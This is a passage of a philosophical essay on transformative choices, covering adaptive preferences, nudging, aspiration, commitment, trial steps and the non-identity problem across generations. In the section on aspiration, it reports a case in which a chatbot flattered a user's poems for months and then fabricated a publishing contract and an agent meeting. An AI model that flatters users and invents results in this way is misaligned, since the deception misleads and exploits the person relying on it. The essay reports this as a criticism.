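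More specific questions can produce better evidence. A teenage mother who is glad she had her child may also say that she left school and misses it. Her love for the child explains her gladness, but it would not lead her to invent that loss. A parent's regret can also be more informative than a parent's gladness, because attachment to the child makes regret less likely and so leaves fewer other explanations for it.

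This use of approval requires a standard of good and bad other than approval itself. If later approval made a change good, every change that people later approved of would be good by definition. People who think well-being consists in satisfied desires come close to this view. Harman notes that for them, satisfying later desires helps make a choice right, whereas on her own view being glad is only a reason to think the choice was right. But in a self-ratifying choice, they too would need another way to choose between the options. Someone who wants to use approval as evidence could judge the change by its effects on health or friendship, or by values that the person held both before and after it.

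### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they were sour anyway. The political theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after this story and made it the standard example of an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to the options she has. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) describes the typical case as someone who scales back her desires to fit what is probable or at least possible. It reports Elster's charge that such preferences are not autonomous, which several later writers have taken up.

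Elster distinguished adaptation from two other ways preferences change. If the fox had tasted the grapes and found them sour, he would have learned something. If he had decided that longing for them was making him miserable and trained himself to stop, he would have changed himself deliberately. Adaptation in Elster's sense happens without the person intending it or learning anything new about the rejected option.

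Learning and adaptation can be hard to tell apart from outside. Elster suggested checking whether the preference reverses when the options do. Suppose someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer city life. If she has learned what the city offers, she should still prefer it after having to move back. If she starts preferring the country again as soon as she returns, she was probably adapting each time. This check is of little use for irrevocable changes, such as becoming a parent or a vampire.

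Adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. A runner who injures her knee might take up swimming because she can no longer run, and come to love it. If she thinks about how this happened and is content with the result, it would be odd to call her love of swimming irrational or to tell her to disregard it.

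Her love of swimming is still no evidence that the injury was good for her. Bruckner's defence supports acting on an adaptive preference once one has it, but not using that preference to judge the change that produced it. Adaptation tends to make people content with bad circumstances as well as good ones, so it pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. If a change also alters the standards people use to judge their preferences, it may also produce their endorsement on reflection.

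### How people with disabilities rate their lives

People can easily misuse the idea of adaptation to dismiss others whose lives they don't understand. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities and found that just over half of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this the "disability paradox" because most outside observers would expect such lives to be much worse.

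People with disabilities may rate their lives favourably because they have lowered their hopes to match what they can do. But outsiders may instead be wrong about what those lives are like. Someone who has never been disabled may picture only what he would lose, and forget that he would still have friends and interests and would learn new ways of doing things. If he attributes every favourable report to lowered hopes and accepts every unfavourable one at face value, no report could change his mind.

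In the interviews, nearly half of this group did not call their quality of life good or excellent, which suggests that adaptation does not make everyone content. Their ratings are therefore some evidence of how good their lives are, but they do not show whether becoming disabled was good for them. A woman can have an excellent life in a wheelchair and still want to walk. Comparing her ratings from before and after she became disabled is even harder, because she may now mean something different by a "good" life.

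Deafness raises this problem in a sharper form, because many deaf adults prefer their lives to the hearing lives they might have had. Harman reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the view that this preference is sour grapes, and Harman doesn't think it is misguided either. Harman objects to some deaf advocates' argument that because everyone should be glad these adults are deaf, everyone should have preferred them to be deaf when they were babies. It is reasonable to value the adults as they are because deafness has shaped their characters, but nobody has that reason for leaving a baby deaf, since deafness has not yet shaped the baby's character.

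This criticism of the argument does not depend on Harman's more controversial claim that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Nor does she think that parents should remove every trait that would burden their child. For example, she denies that they should change a child's race or sexual orientation to spare the child prejudice, though she admits that it is hard to explain why deafness differs. Neither deaf people's gladness that they are deaf nor hearing people's gladness that they can hear can settle whether deafness is a harm, because deafness and hearing shape people's lives equally deeply.

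### "As judged by themselves"

Governments sometimes appeal to people's later approval to justify influencing their choices. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended steering people towards better choices without removing options, for example by listing healthy dishes first on a cafeteria menu. They aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

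In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) argues that this test usually works well. A man with heart disease who keeps forgetting his pills will welcome reminders from his doctor, because he already wants to take them. A smoker who has tried to quit may be grateful for the disturbing pictures on cigarette packets that finally made him stop. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. Sunstein reports that Sugden also doubts whether people commonly admit to problems of self-control, but when Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70 per cent said they had such a problem. These people want help beforehand and approve of it afterwards, so the nudge did not create their approval.

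The test becomes less useful when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines a woman who ends up in a cheap health plan with limited cover because it is the default, likes it and does not switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as well, so both defaults pass the test. Sunstein says the test still rules out any default she would dislike afterwards, but he accepts that officials must consider her welfare directly to choose between the two. A government that could make anyone love it would pass the test whatever it did. Sunstein recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the regime's victim has come to love Big Brother.

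In 2019 Paul and Sunstein applied this worry to transformative experiences. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) describes the problem they raised: if a nudge changes a person's values, she may approve of it later only because it changed them. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy with their choices either way. They think asking about welfare may settle the matter, although such different goods are hard to compare.

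Pettigrew treats the test as a third-person version of the reasoning that Harman criticised, and tries to repair the test. An obvious repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. He applies this requirement to two people whom the government might nudge into adopting a child. Each would keep his present values if he stayed childless.

| | Childless life | Parent's life |
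|---|---|---|
| Reluctant adopter, before | 12 | 8 |
| Reluctant adopter, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Eager adopter, before | 120 | 128 |
| Eager adopter, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The reluctant adopter would object beforehand, so a nudge to adopt fails the double test. The eager adopter prefers parenthood both before and after, so the nudge passes. But it would lead him to a life he would rate at only 12, when he could have had one he would have kept rating at 120.

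Pettigrew therefore keeps the requirement of approval at both times but applies it to the weighted averages from his theory of changing selves. Suppose that before adopting, each gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his later self 1/4. The results are:

- Reluctant adopter: adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, and staying childless scores 12.
- Eager adopter: adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, and staying childless scores 120.

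The nudge is now illegitimate for the eager adopter but legitimate for the reluctant one if his averages still favour parenthood after he adopts.

This result is surprising because Pettigrew introduced the reluctant adopter as someone whom the government should not nudge. The later rating of 128 would decide the matter even if his later self had a weight of only 1/20, because adopting would still score 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 128 = 14. The more devotion a nudge produces, the more easily it passes the repaired test. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to later values that they find morally abhorrent, which might protect someone from becoming an admirer of Big Brother but would not protect him from a harmless enthusiasm that he doesn't want.

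The repaired test is also hard to apply, because officials would need to know how much weight people give to their later selves. Pettigrew suggests they could learn something from people's statements and past choices. But many people have never settled on any weights. For them, he would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that, if they considered the question, they would choose weights that favoured the nudge both before and after it.

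Pettigrew considers whether a nudge without such evidence would violate a person's autonomy. On one influential view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on how they acquired them. The reluctant adopter might well do so once he loved his child, so on that view he could not complain. Pettigrew still objects to the nudge because the government is responsible for it. He argues that a government allowed to shape its citizens' aims this way has too much power over them, as it would if it put party propaganda into schools.

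## Ways to choose without knowing the value in advance

Anne can't settle her choice by predicting that she will be glad she made it. If she also has too little experience to imagine a mother's life, she must choose without knowing the value of one of her two options. Paul, Callard, Chang and Ullmann-Margalit have each proposed a way to make such a choice.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul keeps the standard theory but changes what Anne should evaluate. Anne may not know what motherhood would be like, but she can know how much she wants to find out, and to discover who she would become. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of revelation. *Choosing to be changed* quotes her: "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". If discovery is worth 6 to Anne and continuing with the life she knows is worth 5, she should have a child. On these grounds, staying childless is rational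 only if she prefers not to find out.

The rule works well for a would-be soldier in the same paper who has no patriotic motive or family tradition of service and simply wants to know what battle is like. She cannot evaluate combat in advance, but she knows how strongly she wants to experience it. Paul offers revelation only to people who want to decide by what their lives will be like, and there may be fewer of them than Paul assumes. *Transformative decisions* (Reuter and Messerli, 2018) presents data in which the value of experiencing an outcome often played only a minor part in people's decisions. But this might be because people tend to concentrate on whatever is easy to evaluate.

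The calculation is incomplete for people who care about the experience. Paul objects to deciding by the known value of a grandchild because the unknown value of motherhood could outweigh it. The same objection applies to the known value of discovery. Anne can base her decision on discovery only if she stops caring how motherhood turns out.

Chang objects that Paul has replaced the original problem with a related but easier one. Her example is Mike May, who regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness. She argues that how seeing would feel mattered in his choice, but so did what sight would bring into his life, such as new skills and sunsets shared with his wife.

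Other people also have a stake in many of these choices. According to *Choosing to be changed*, we shouldn't be satisfied if an expectant mother says she became pregnant to discover what parenthood was like. We would expect her to mention wanting to love and care for a child. A husband would be equally unhappy to learn that his wife had married him out of curiosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could reply that this is a moral objection, and that it applies equally to any self-interested choice. That reply seems right, but it doesn't help parents deciding whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. Their curiosity should matter very little compared with what the child's life would be like.

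*Choosing to be changed* also argues that revelation neglects what the chooser already cares about. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't tell what the work would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go whatever the experience is like. Relying on existing values suits Julia because hers clearly support one option. When a person's values support both options, the paper allows curiosity to break the tie. This approach comes close to the rule of choosing by present preferences, though, and is open to the same charge of parochialism.

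Valuing revelation doesn't help someone choose when both options would transform them, an objection raised in the encyclopedia. Ullmann-Margalit's gifted young person, who must become either a concert pianist or a mathematician, will discover a new self either way, so valuing discovery for its own sake gives her no reason to prefer one career over the other. This is the most damaging objection to Paul's proposal, because it applies even to someone with no dependants and unlimited curiosity.

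### Working towards a value one only partly understands

Callard proposes aspiration, which she defines as "the rational process by which we work to care ..." something new (quoted in Katsafanas 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*). The aspirant sees that she could come to have a value and tries to acquire it, though she understands it only partly. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic", meaning they are provisional and anticipate a good she cannot yet fully appreciate.

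Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* gives the example of someone who has had little interest in classical music but decides to learn to appreciate it. She can't yet act out of love for the music. She might go to concerts to impress a friend, but that wouldn't explain why she listens again at home alone. Her proleptic reason is that the music seems to contain something worth hearing, and she is missing most of it. When a symphony bores her, she can take this to mean she has more to learn. She gets a better idea of what she is looking for as she learns, so she doesn't need to know the music's full value when she starts.

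Aspiration can also guide a choice between two new lives. The young person who might become a pianist or a mathematician already partly understands what each career offers, and she can learn more by practising both. Aspiration doesn't help the man who feared becoming a boring parent, because he saw nothing in a parent's values that he wanted to acquire.

A more serious difficulty is telling an aspirant from someone whom others are moulding. A recruit to a cult may begin with a vague sense that its members have found something valuable. She studies hard, and when their teachings seem empty she blames her own lack of understanding, just as the music student does when she is bored. The habit of distrusting one's present reactions lets people learn to love difficult things, but it also makes them easy to exploit. The recruit's effort and later approval don't distinguish her from the student,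 and neither does outside influence, because most students need teachers. Paul commented on Callard's theory in *Aspiring to be rational* (2021), written for a symposium on Callard's book.

The difference may be whether the learner can criticise what she is learning. A good music teacher introduces her student to rival styles and equips her to disagree with the teacher's taste, while a cult tries to prevent such comparisons. This test helps but is incomplete, because someone could freely examine a worthless ideal and still adopt it. The learner is also badly placed to check whether the value is real, because by her own account she doesn't yet understand it.

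Ji examines the same danger in people who turn to AI systems for guidance. A security guard in Guangdong, China, showed his poems to a chatbot, which praised them over several months. It then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30 per cent royalty, and told him where to meet an agent. The meeting never took place. When he realised that the chatbot had made everything up, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office.

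Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people aspire to. The special danger of AI, in Ji's view, is "algorithmic compression", in which a system turns many slow and revisable influences into one fast, closed path. A future can then seem to be a person's own choice before she has tested it. Ji calls this the illusion of opting, and argues that we should judge AI systems by whether they protect people's "meta-capacity", the socially supported ability to form, question and revise their ends. The paper proposes three requirements:

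- **Existential honesty:** a system should acknowledge what it cannot predict and which values its advice assumes.
- **Ecological rationality:** its guidance should fit people's circumstances, including how well they could recover from a mistake.
- **Counterfactual reparation:** institutions should keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and help people return to paths that it closed off.

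Ji expects the harm to fall most heavily on disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted guides and less room for error. On this argument, a plausible test for moulding is whether the person can still question the end as well as the means. Ji supports the argument with cases and philosophical reasoning rather than measurements, so it doesn't establish how often AI advice moulds people. An overbearing careers teacher could narrow a student's ambitions in much the same way, though a widely used AI system could do it to far more people.

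### Creating a reason by committing oneself

In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang argues that some reasons exist because of an act of will. Her proposal is for choices that the reasons a person already has don't settle. She observes that some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving, and she doubts that facts about their psychology and circumstances fully explain the difference.

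Chang's 2015 paper illustrates this with a child who wants a new toy. The toy would make her feel safe and happy, which is good, so her parent has a reason to buy it. Chang calls this a "given" reason because it doesn't depend on the parent's will. If the parent has also committed himself to the child's needs and interests, her wish gives him a second, "will-based" reason to buy it.

Given reasons take priority over will-based ones. If the toy would be bad for the child, her parent shouldn't buy it, whatever he has committed himself to. Will-based reasons can decide the matter only when given reasons don't settle the choice, as happens when two options are "on a par". Such options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. If two careers were equally good, a small pay rise in one would make it better, but if they are on a par, it need not. A person choosing between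 options on a par can commit herself to one and so create a reason to choose it.

Chang mentions a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her comfortable life to volunteer as a doctor in a war-torn region. Suppose her given reasons for the two lives are on a par. By committing herself to the volunteer work, she makes her future patients' needs count for more in her decision. On Chang's view, the choice itself changes who she is, because it changes her reasons before she has treated anyone.

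Philosophers have long worried that if willing could create reasons, people could justify anything. G.A. Cohen raised this objection against Christine Korsgaard's theory, imagining a member of the Mafia who gives himself a reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps by deciding to do it. Chang blocks that conclusion by giving priority to given reasons. But it is still hard to see how a commitment could justify the surgeon's choice of one life over the other. If she had committed herself to staying in Hollywood, she would have had most reason to stay. Either commitment would create the reasons that support it, much as each option in a self-ratifying choice leads the person who takes it to approve of it. While she is still deciding, she can't rely on a reason that she will have only if she decides one way.

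If she is tempted to turn back at the airport, her commitment gives her a reason to go on that she would otherwise lack. The theory therefore justifies perseverance better than it justifies the original choice, which it mostly describes. Even this limited role is controversial. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that the power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that attempts to explain it by social practices, moral principles, human interests or values are inadequate.

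Anne would also have trouble applying the theory, because options can seem to be on a par just because the chooser doesn't know enough about them. If motherhood would be much better or much worse for her than travelling, her given reasons haven't run out, and a commitment can't override them. Chang thinks prospective parents can roughly estimate the value of parenthood, so some of them could recognise parity, but someone who accepts Paul's view of their ignorance can't be so confident.

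### Following one's gut

People who can't settle a choice by reasoning sometimes trust their intuition instead. *Deciding to be authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five experiments in the United States on when people think this is appropriate. In the first, 654 adults each read about a choice in one of twelve areas of life, in which a gut feeling favoured one option and careful analysis favoured the other. In the romantic version, the participant feels an immediate connection with Alex and none with Taylor, but a scoring system developed with a relationship counsellor then rates Alex a 35 per cent match and Taylor 65 per cent. The analysis was already complete, so nobody could prefer intuition just to save effort. Participants still thought intuition deserved a larger role in some areas, such as romance, than in others, such as investment.

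The fourth experiment tested whether authenticity helps to explain such differences. The researchers told 177 participants that a man was making an important decision, and that reflecting his true self in it was either extremely important to him or not at all important. When authenticity mattered to him, participants rated intuition as a more appropriate basis for his choice, by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to have him follow a recommendation from a human expert or an AI system. Their views on deliberation didn't change significantly. A fifth experiment, with 526 people, found the same pattern when it specified that the decision was about romance, charity or investment.

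These results suggest that people think an authentic choice should come from the chooser herself, but they don't show that she should avoid thinking it through. They also cover only how people believe one should decide in imaginary cases, not whether intuitive choices turn out better. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* analysed 21,739 judgments in which users of a quiz app guessed strangers' characteristics from short videos. The users preferred intuition, but were no more accurate with it than with deliberation. Predicting one's own future self may be different, but even there, a person's preference for intuition is no evidence that it is reliable.

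### Taking small steps and keeping a way back

Ullmann-Margalit recommends making a big decision in a way that softens the break between the old life and the new one and keeps a way back. A couple considering marriage, for example, might live together first. Chang likewise mentions waiting to see, or dividing the choice into smaller ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, researcher Shahar Hechtlinger's simple strategies for transformative decisions include taking incremental steps, imagining one's ideal self and considering future regret.

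Suppose a woman thinks that marriage to her partner is equally likely to suit her, which would be worth 10 to her, or not to suit her, which would be worth −10. Single life is worth 0. Living together for a year would cost her 1 unit in trouble and delay, but would reveal which kind of marriage to expect. Her options score as follows:

- Marry now: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0
- Live together, then marry only if it suits her: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4

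The trial is worth having because it lets her avoid the bad marriage. But a year of shared habits may also change what she wants, so that she approves of a life she would have rejected at the start. Let q be the chance that she will approve, and therefore marry, even if the marriage doesn't suit her by her original standards. The trial is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × q × (−10) − 1 = 4 − 5q

If q is 0.4, the trial is worth 2 and she should still try it. If q is 1, it is worth −1, because she will marry whatever happens and the trial only delays it. A trial can therefore be useful even if it changes the person judging it, as long as a bad result would lead her to stop often enough. In this example, q has to be below 0.8.

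She could lower q by writing down beforehand what would count as failure, or by asking a friend who knows her well to judge with her. But neither precaution would show whose standards are right. After a year she may think her old list was naive, just as Parfit's Russian might come to think the document he signed in his youth was naive. The calculation uses only the preferences she had before moving in, and someone who gives weight to later preferences wouldn't treat every change in her judgment as an error.

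Parenthood offers fewer useful trials. A couple can look after a nephew for a weekend, but if Paul is right, this tells them little about having a child of their own. They would learn much more from fostering a child for a year, but by then they might already have changed in the ways they wanted to consider beforehand. The most serious objection to the method is that people tend to learn least about a transformation from the steps that are easiest to reverse. A series of these steps can also add up to a change that nobody chose.

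### Choosing for someone else

The proposals of Paul, Callard and Chang depend on the chooser living with the change she chooses, as Anne, the music student and the surgeon would. Choosing for the sake of revelation requires this because the chooser wants to discover who she herself will become. Parents who choose an implant for their child may be curious about how the child will turn out, but it is the child who will discover what that life is like.

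Aspiration also requires a person's own effort. According to Aeon's summary of Callard's view, aspiring connects a person's present and future selves and makes that person responsible for creating themselves. A mother who sends her son to piano lessons may hope he will come to love music, but he becomes an aspirant only when he starts working towards that love himself.

Chang requires that the same person exist before and after the choice, so she sets aside choices about turning into a cockroach or a tree, and about becoming a vampire if vampires are not people. A commitment also creates a reason only for the person who makes it. If a father commits himself to his daughter's career as a violinist, he may gain a reason to pay for her lessons, but his commitment gives her no reason to practise.

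Only Ullmann-Margalit's method can work when one person decides and another changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to prison sentences, since years in prison are likely to transform the prisoner but not the judge. It also reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that judges should allow for such changes, because life without parole rules out using any later evidence about the prisoner. On Ullmann-Margalit's approach, prison life should be more like life outside, and prisoners should have a real chance of parole after short periods. A parole board can then review the sentence in light of how the prisoner has changed.

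## When those who decide and those who judge are different people

A prisoner who appears before a parole board is the same person the judge sentenced, however much prison has changed him. But when a choice has effects that last for generations, most of the people who can report on the result were born after the choice was made.

Suppose the two hundred people of a remote island are deciding whether to move to the mainland for good. The move would end their language and way of life, but it would give their descendants hospitals, schools and a wide choice of work. The islanders are the predecessors, who live before the change, and their grandchildren and later descendants are the successors, who live after it. After a handover to AI, the successors might be humans, AI systems or both. The islanders expect that, whether they move or stay, their grandchildren will grow up to be glad of the choice.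 This makes the choice self-ratifying, like the prospective vampire's, but several things that philosophers assume about her are not true of the islanders.

### How a society differs from a person

Pettigrew's method of putting two sets of values on one scale requires someone to compare how much they wanted things before and after the change. A new vampire can do this because she has lived both lives. Islanders who move to the mainland at forty can too, although they will know it as migrants rather than natives. Their grandchildren can't make the comparison, and nobody will be able to once the last person born on the island has died.

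A society also has no experiences of its own. Anne experiences being a mother, but an island community experiences nothing beyond what each islander does. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that groups can still go through transformative change. A group may lack conscious states of the kind individuals have, but it can have beliefs, values and preferences. It forms them directly, by endorsing statements about what it believes and cares about, or indirectly, by acting in ways that make sense given certain priorities. So a company that hires someone or adopts a new policy may end up with preferences that conflict with its earlier ones.

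This is convincing for personal transformation, but less so for epistemic transformation. Paul's argument about parenthood is about people who choose based on what their own lives would be like, whereas the islanders are choosing mainly for others. The islanders still can't foresee what their descendants will value, so Ullmann-Margalit's argument fits them better than Paul's does.

The islanders will also disagree. Suppose that 120 vote to go and 80 to stay, and that the island can't support 80 people alone. The vote would then force the 80 to leave. A person choosing for herself may be torn, but she has no dissenting minority to overrule. Even if the grandchildren of the 80 later approve of the move, their grandparents still objected to it. Disagreement also complicates the claim that the society's values have changed. The 120 may already have cared more about opportunity than tradition.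 In that case, the vote would only have settled which of two existing outlooks the children grew up with, and the society's values would have changed without anyone changing their mind.

Above all, the question becomes moral as well as prudential. If the prospective vampire gives up years of contentment to stay true to her present ideals, she bears the loss herself, whereas islanders who keep their descendants poor for the sake of their own ideals impose the loss on people who can neither bargain with them nor punish them. A person's later self can't bargain with her either, but most people care about their own old age without needing a moral argument. The size of this difference depends on how much of a person survives a transformation.

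### Whether transformation replaces the person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a replacement model, on which someone who goes through a transformative experience is replaced by a new person. A single life would then resemble a succession of generations. Paul offers a version of this idea in *The Paradox of Empathy*. She defines a self by its core preferences and values, and regards a person as a chain of selves. When a core value changes, a new self replaces the old one, although the person continues.

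According to the encyclopedia, Molouki and colleagues (2020) found that people see changes to morality and personality as the most drastic. People also see unwanted changes as more drastic than welcome ones, because they expect their future selves to improve. If people are readier to say "that would no longer be me" when they dislike a change, they may only be expressing that dislike.

Rebecca Chan used the idea of replacement against Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that self-interest gives everyone a reason to try to believe in God. If p is the probability that God exists and rewards believers with endless happiness, then

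EU(believing) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (some finite amount) = ∞

The result is the same for any p above zero, and no finite pleasure of an unbelieving life can match it. According to the encyclopedia, Chan (2019) replies in *Transformed By Faith* that the happiness would not benefit the unbeliever, because faith would turn him into a different person. If he counts only benefits to himself, he must leave the infinite happiness out of his calculation. He might still want the believer to be happy, as he might want a friend to be, but the Wager would then appeal to his generosity instead of his self-interest.

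Chan distinguishes a person's metaphysical identity, which she thinks survives conversion, from his practical identity, which consists of his core preferences, life goals and way of navigating the world. She thinks practical identity is what matters for self-interest. But if the person survives conversion, a defender of Pascal can say that he will be there to enjoy heaven. Suppose an unbeliever learned that he would convert next year and then suffer a long, painful illness. The conversion would hardly relieve him, since he would expect to feel the pain himself whatever he believed by then. Presumably the same is true of happiness.

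*Self-transformation and the Varieties of Prudence* (Gubler, 2020) suggests that prudence may include two kinds of concern, which helps explain why both sides seem partly right. "Thin" concern is for a person's well-being, including pleasures and pains. "Thick" concern is for a person's projects and commitments, and is possible only while the same self continues. On this view, the unbeliever can have thin concern for the believer's happiness but not thick concern for his life of prayer. Chan's argument then works against someone who offers the unbeliever a meaningful life of faith, but not against someone who offers him pleasure.

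Neither kind of concern extends to distant generations. Most of the islanders will die before their great-grandchildren are born, and they will feel none of their descendants' pleasures or pains. Gubler is open to the idea that people have something like prudential concern for those they strongly identify with, such as their children. That might cover grandchildren, but hardly someone born three hundred years from now. If the happiness of distant successors gives predecessors a reason to act, it is a moral reason.

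People may even disagree about whether anyone has survived. *Animal Interrupted* examines conventionalism, the view that persons are partly made up of practices and attitudes of care, much as nations are partly made up of conventions. Suppose a woman believes she can't outlive her body, and learns that in six months the government will send her through a machine that destroys it and builds a new one elsewhere with the same psychology. By the time she steps in, she has come to care about psychological continuity instead, and she expects to survive. Some conventionalists say that she does, because her outlook on the day is what counts. Others think it arbitrary to favour one stage of her life, and say that she dies by her earlier standards and survives by her later ones. The islanders could have the same dispute with their grandchildren if the islanders define their people by its language and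 the grandchildren define it by ancestry. The islanders would then say that their people ended with the move, and the grandchildren would say that it lives on.

### Successors who owe their existence to the choice

The islanders' choice affects which descendants they have as well as what those descendants value. Parfit illustrates the first effect in *The Further Future* with a community that must choose between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but the Risky Policy carries dangers after that. The community chooses it and enjoys a somewhat higher standard of living, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. But under the safer policy, people would have met different partners and conceived children at different times, so the victims would never have been born. If their lives were worth living despite the catastrophe, the Risky Policy was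 not worse for them.

Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Sauchelli, in *Introduction to the Collection*, presents it as a conflict among claims that many people accept:

1. No act is wrong unless it leaves somebody, alive now or in the future, worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. An act that brings a person into existence does not make things worse for that person if their life is worth living.
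3. Some acts that give people lives worth living are still wrong.

Harman's fourteen-year-old, who would have a different child if she waited, resembles one of Parfit's own examples.

Nilanjan Das and Paul argue in *Transformative Choice and the Non-Identity Problem* (2020) that a problem with the same structure can arise within one life. Suppose a teacher is considering a job in the secret service. She knows it would make her suspicious and lonely, though her life would still be worth living and she would value who she had become. If she kept teaching, she would change little and be better off. If she takes the job, her suspicious future self seems to have no complaint about that decision, because that self would not otherwise have existed.

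Gubler objects that Das and Paul's account equivocates. The teacher's case shows how it could equivocate between persons and selves. If the question is about the person, she exists whichever job she takes, and joining the secret service leaves her worse off than she could have been. If it is about selves, she is choosing for a different self, and her decision no longer seems to be a matter of prudence.

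The islanders' case doesn't have this ambiguity. On most accounts of identity, their distant descendants on the mainland and those they would have had on the island are different people. Wolf rejects such accounts in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, arguing that our criteria for identity across possible worlds are too vague to support these fine distinctions, and that the same child could be born genetically impaired or healthy. But this is hard to apply to the great-grandchildren of couples who would otherwise never have met, and harder still to AI systems that nobody would have built.

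Non-identity limits what successors' approval can show. A mainland great-grandson who is glad of the move may be glad that he exists, pleased with his life, or convinced that the islanders were right to go. Wallace's account of affirmation suggests that people who love their lives will usually be glad of whatever made those lives possible. The great-grandson's report that his life is good is more informative, but some victims of the Risky Policy could have said the same. His belief that the islanders chose rightly is about the choice itself, but owing his existence to that choice gives him no special authority to judge it, since different people would have lived on the island if the islanders had stayed.

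His approval also can't clear the islanders of harming him. If the move gave him a life worth living, it did not make him worse off, so he has no complaint of harm to withdraw. Any remaining complaint belongs to someone else, such as the 80 who voted to stay, or is about something other than harm to a particular person.

In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) proposed principles under which people can benefit from being brought into existence. An act can then be wrong because the people it creates benefit less than other people would have. If moving would produce a thousand people with lives worth 6 each, and staying would produce a different thousand with lives worth 8, there is a reason to stay even though moving harms nobody. The comparison requires a measure of well-being independent of both groups' values, since each might rate its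 own way of life higher.

### Choosing for a child

Infants already exist when their parents choose for them, but they don't yet have values that could guide the choice. According to ENT & Audiology News, clinicians offer cochlear implants to children as young as nine months, and those who receive them before 18 months make the greatest gains in spoken language and quality of life. Parents who waited until their child could decide would miss this period. Research cited in the article found that Deaf parents are more likely to prioritize their child's connection to Deaf culture, and to doubt that a child can comfortably have both an implant and a Deaf identity.

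The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the choice of whether to give a deaf child implants to the non-identity problem, because a child who grows up hearing may become a radically different person from the one who would have grown up in a deaf community. Whichever way her parents choose, if she can't tell what the other life would have been worth to her, she can't easily show that they harmed her. The National Deaf Children's Society quotes a deaf child without implants who is happy and thinks their parents made the right decision, and a child who has had implants since infancy might say the same.

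The comparison with non-identity is misleading if taken literally, because the infant survives the operation. If it left her in constant pain, she could complain about it later, whatever kind of person she had become. A better comparison is that neither infants nor future generations have a view about the choice before it is made. Someone who becomes a vampire overrides values she already has, but an infant's parents override none of hers, so any conflict is between their values and the ones she will acquire.

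Parents also have a defense that the islanders may lack. Leaving a child without an implant until she is ten has lasting effects too, so her parents can't avoid deciding for her. The islanders, however, may lose little by waiting another ten years.

Schools and universities shape the values of whole generations. Citing Paul and John Quiggin's *Transformative Education* (2020), the encyclopedia notes that university mission statements appear to treat transforming students as a goal. It also describes Morton's (2021) argument that students may arrive at elite institutions with no wish to preserve the position of an elite, and by graduation have joined it and acquired an interest in protecting it. Because these graduates have disproportionate influence over social policy, they help determine which transformative experiences are available to those who come after them. A system like this can keep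 producing people who approve of it and have the power to maintain it, so their approval wouldn't become better evidence that the system is good just because it lasted for several generations.

Farbod Akhlaghi argues that when adults can choose for themselves, other people have a "moral duty not to interfere" with their using transformative experiences to discover who they will become. So a friend who expects Anne to hate motherhood shouldn't pressure her to stay childless. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* objects that Akhlaghi calls the underlying right highly plausible but gives no independent argument for the duty. Even if the duty exists, it gives the islanders little guidance, because the 120 interfere with the others' lives if they insist on moving, and the 80 do so if they prevent the move. The duty as Akhlaghi states it also doesn't cover the successors, who aren't choosing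 anything yet.

### Altruists whose values may change

Someone who wants to do the most good for everyone may see less difference between her future self and future generations. Sebo and Paul discuss effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. They imagine one choosing between graduate school, law school, and a job in finance that would let her donate much of a large income. In finance she might lose her commitment to giving, or come to think she must spend more on herself to do the most good. If so, she might have learned something, or she might be making excuses for selfishness.

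Someone choosing a career could decide by her present preferences alone, or give equal weight to those she expects to have later. Sebo and Paul think that equal weight is arguably more impartial, because it seems arbitrary to favour her current views over later ones that are at least as informed and rational. But then it is hard to see why she should count only her own preferences, since other people, including those in other generations, may be just as well informed. She might also have to count the preferences she would have acquired in the careers she turns down. If she ignores these, each career could leave her preferring another, since the academic might wish she had become a lawyer, the lawyer a banker and the banker an academic.

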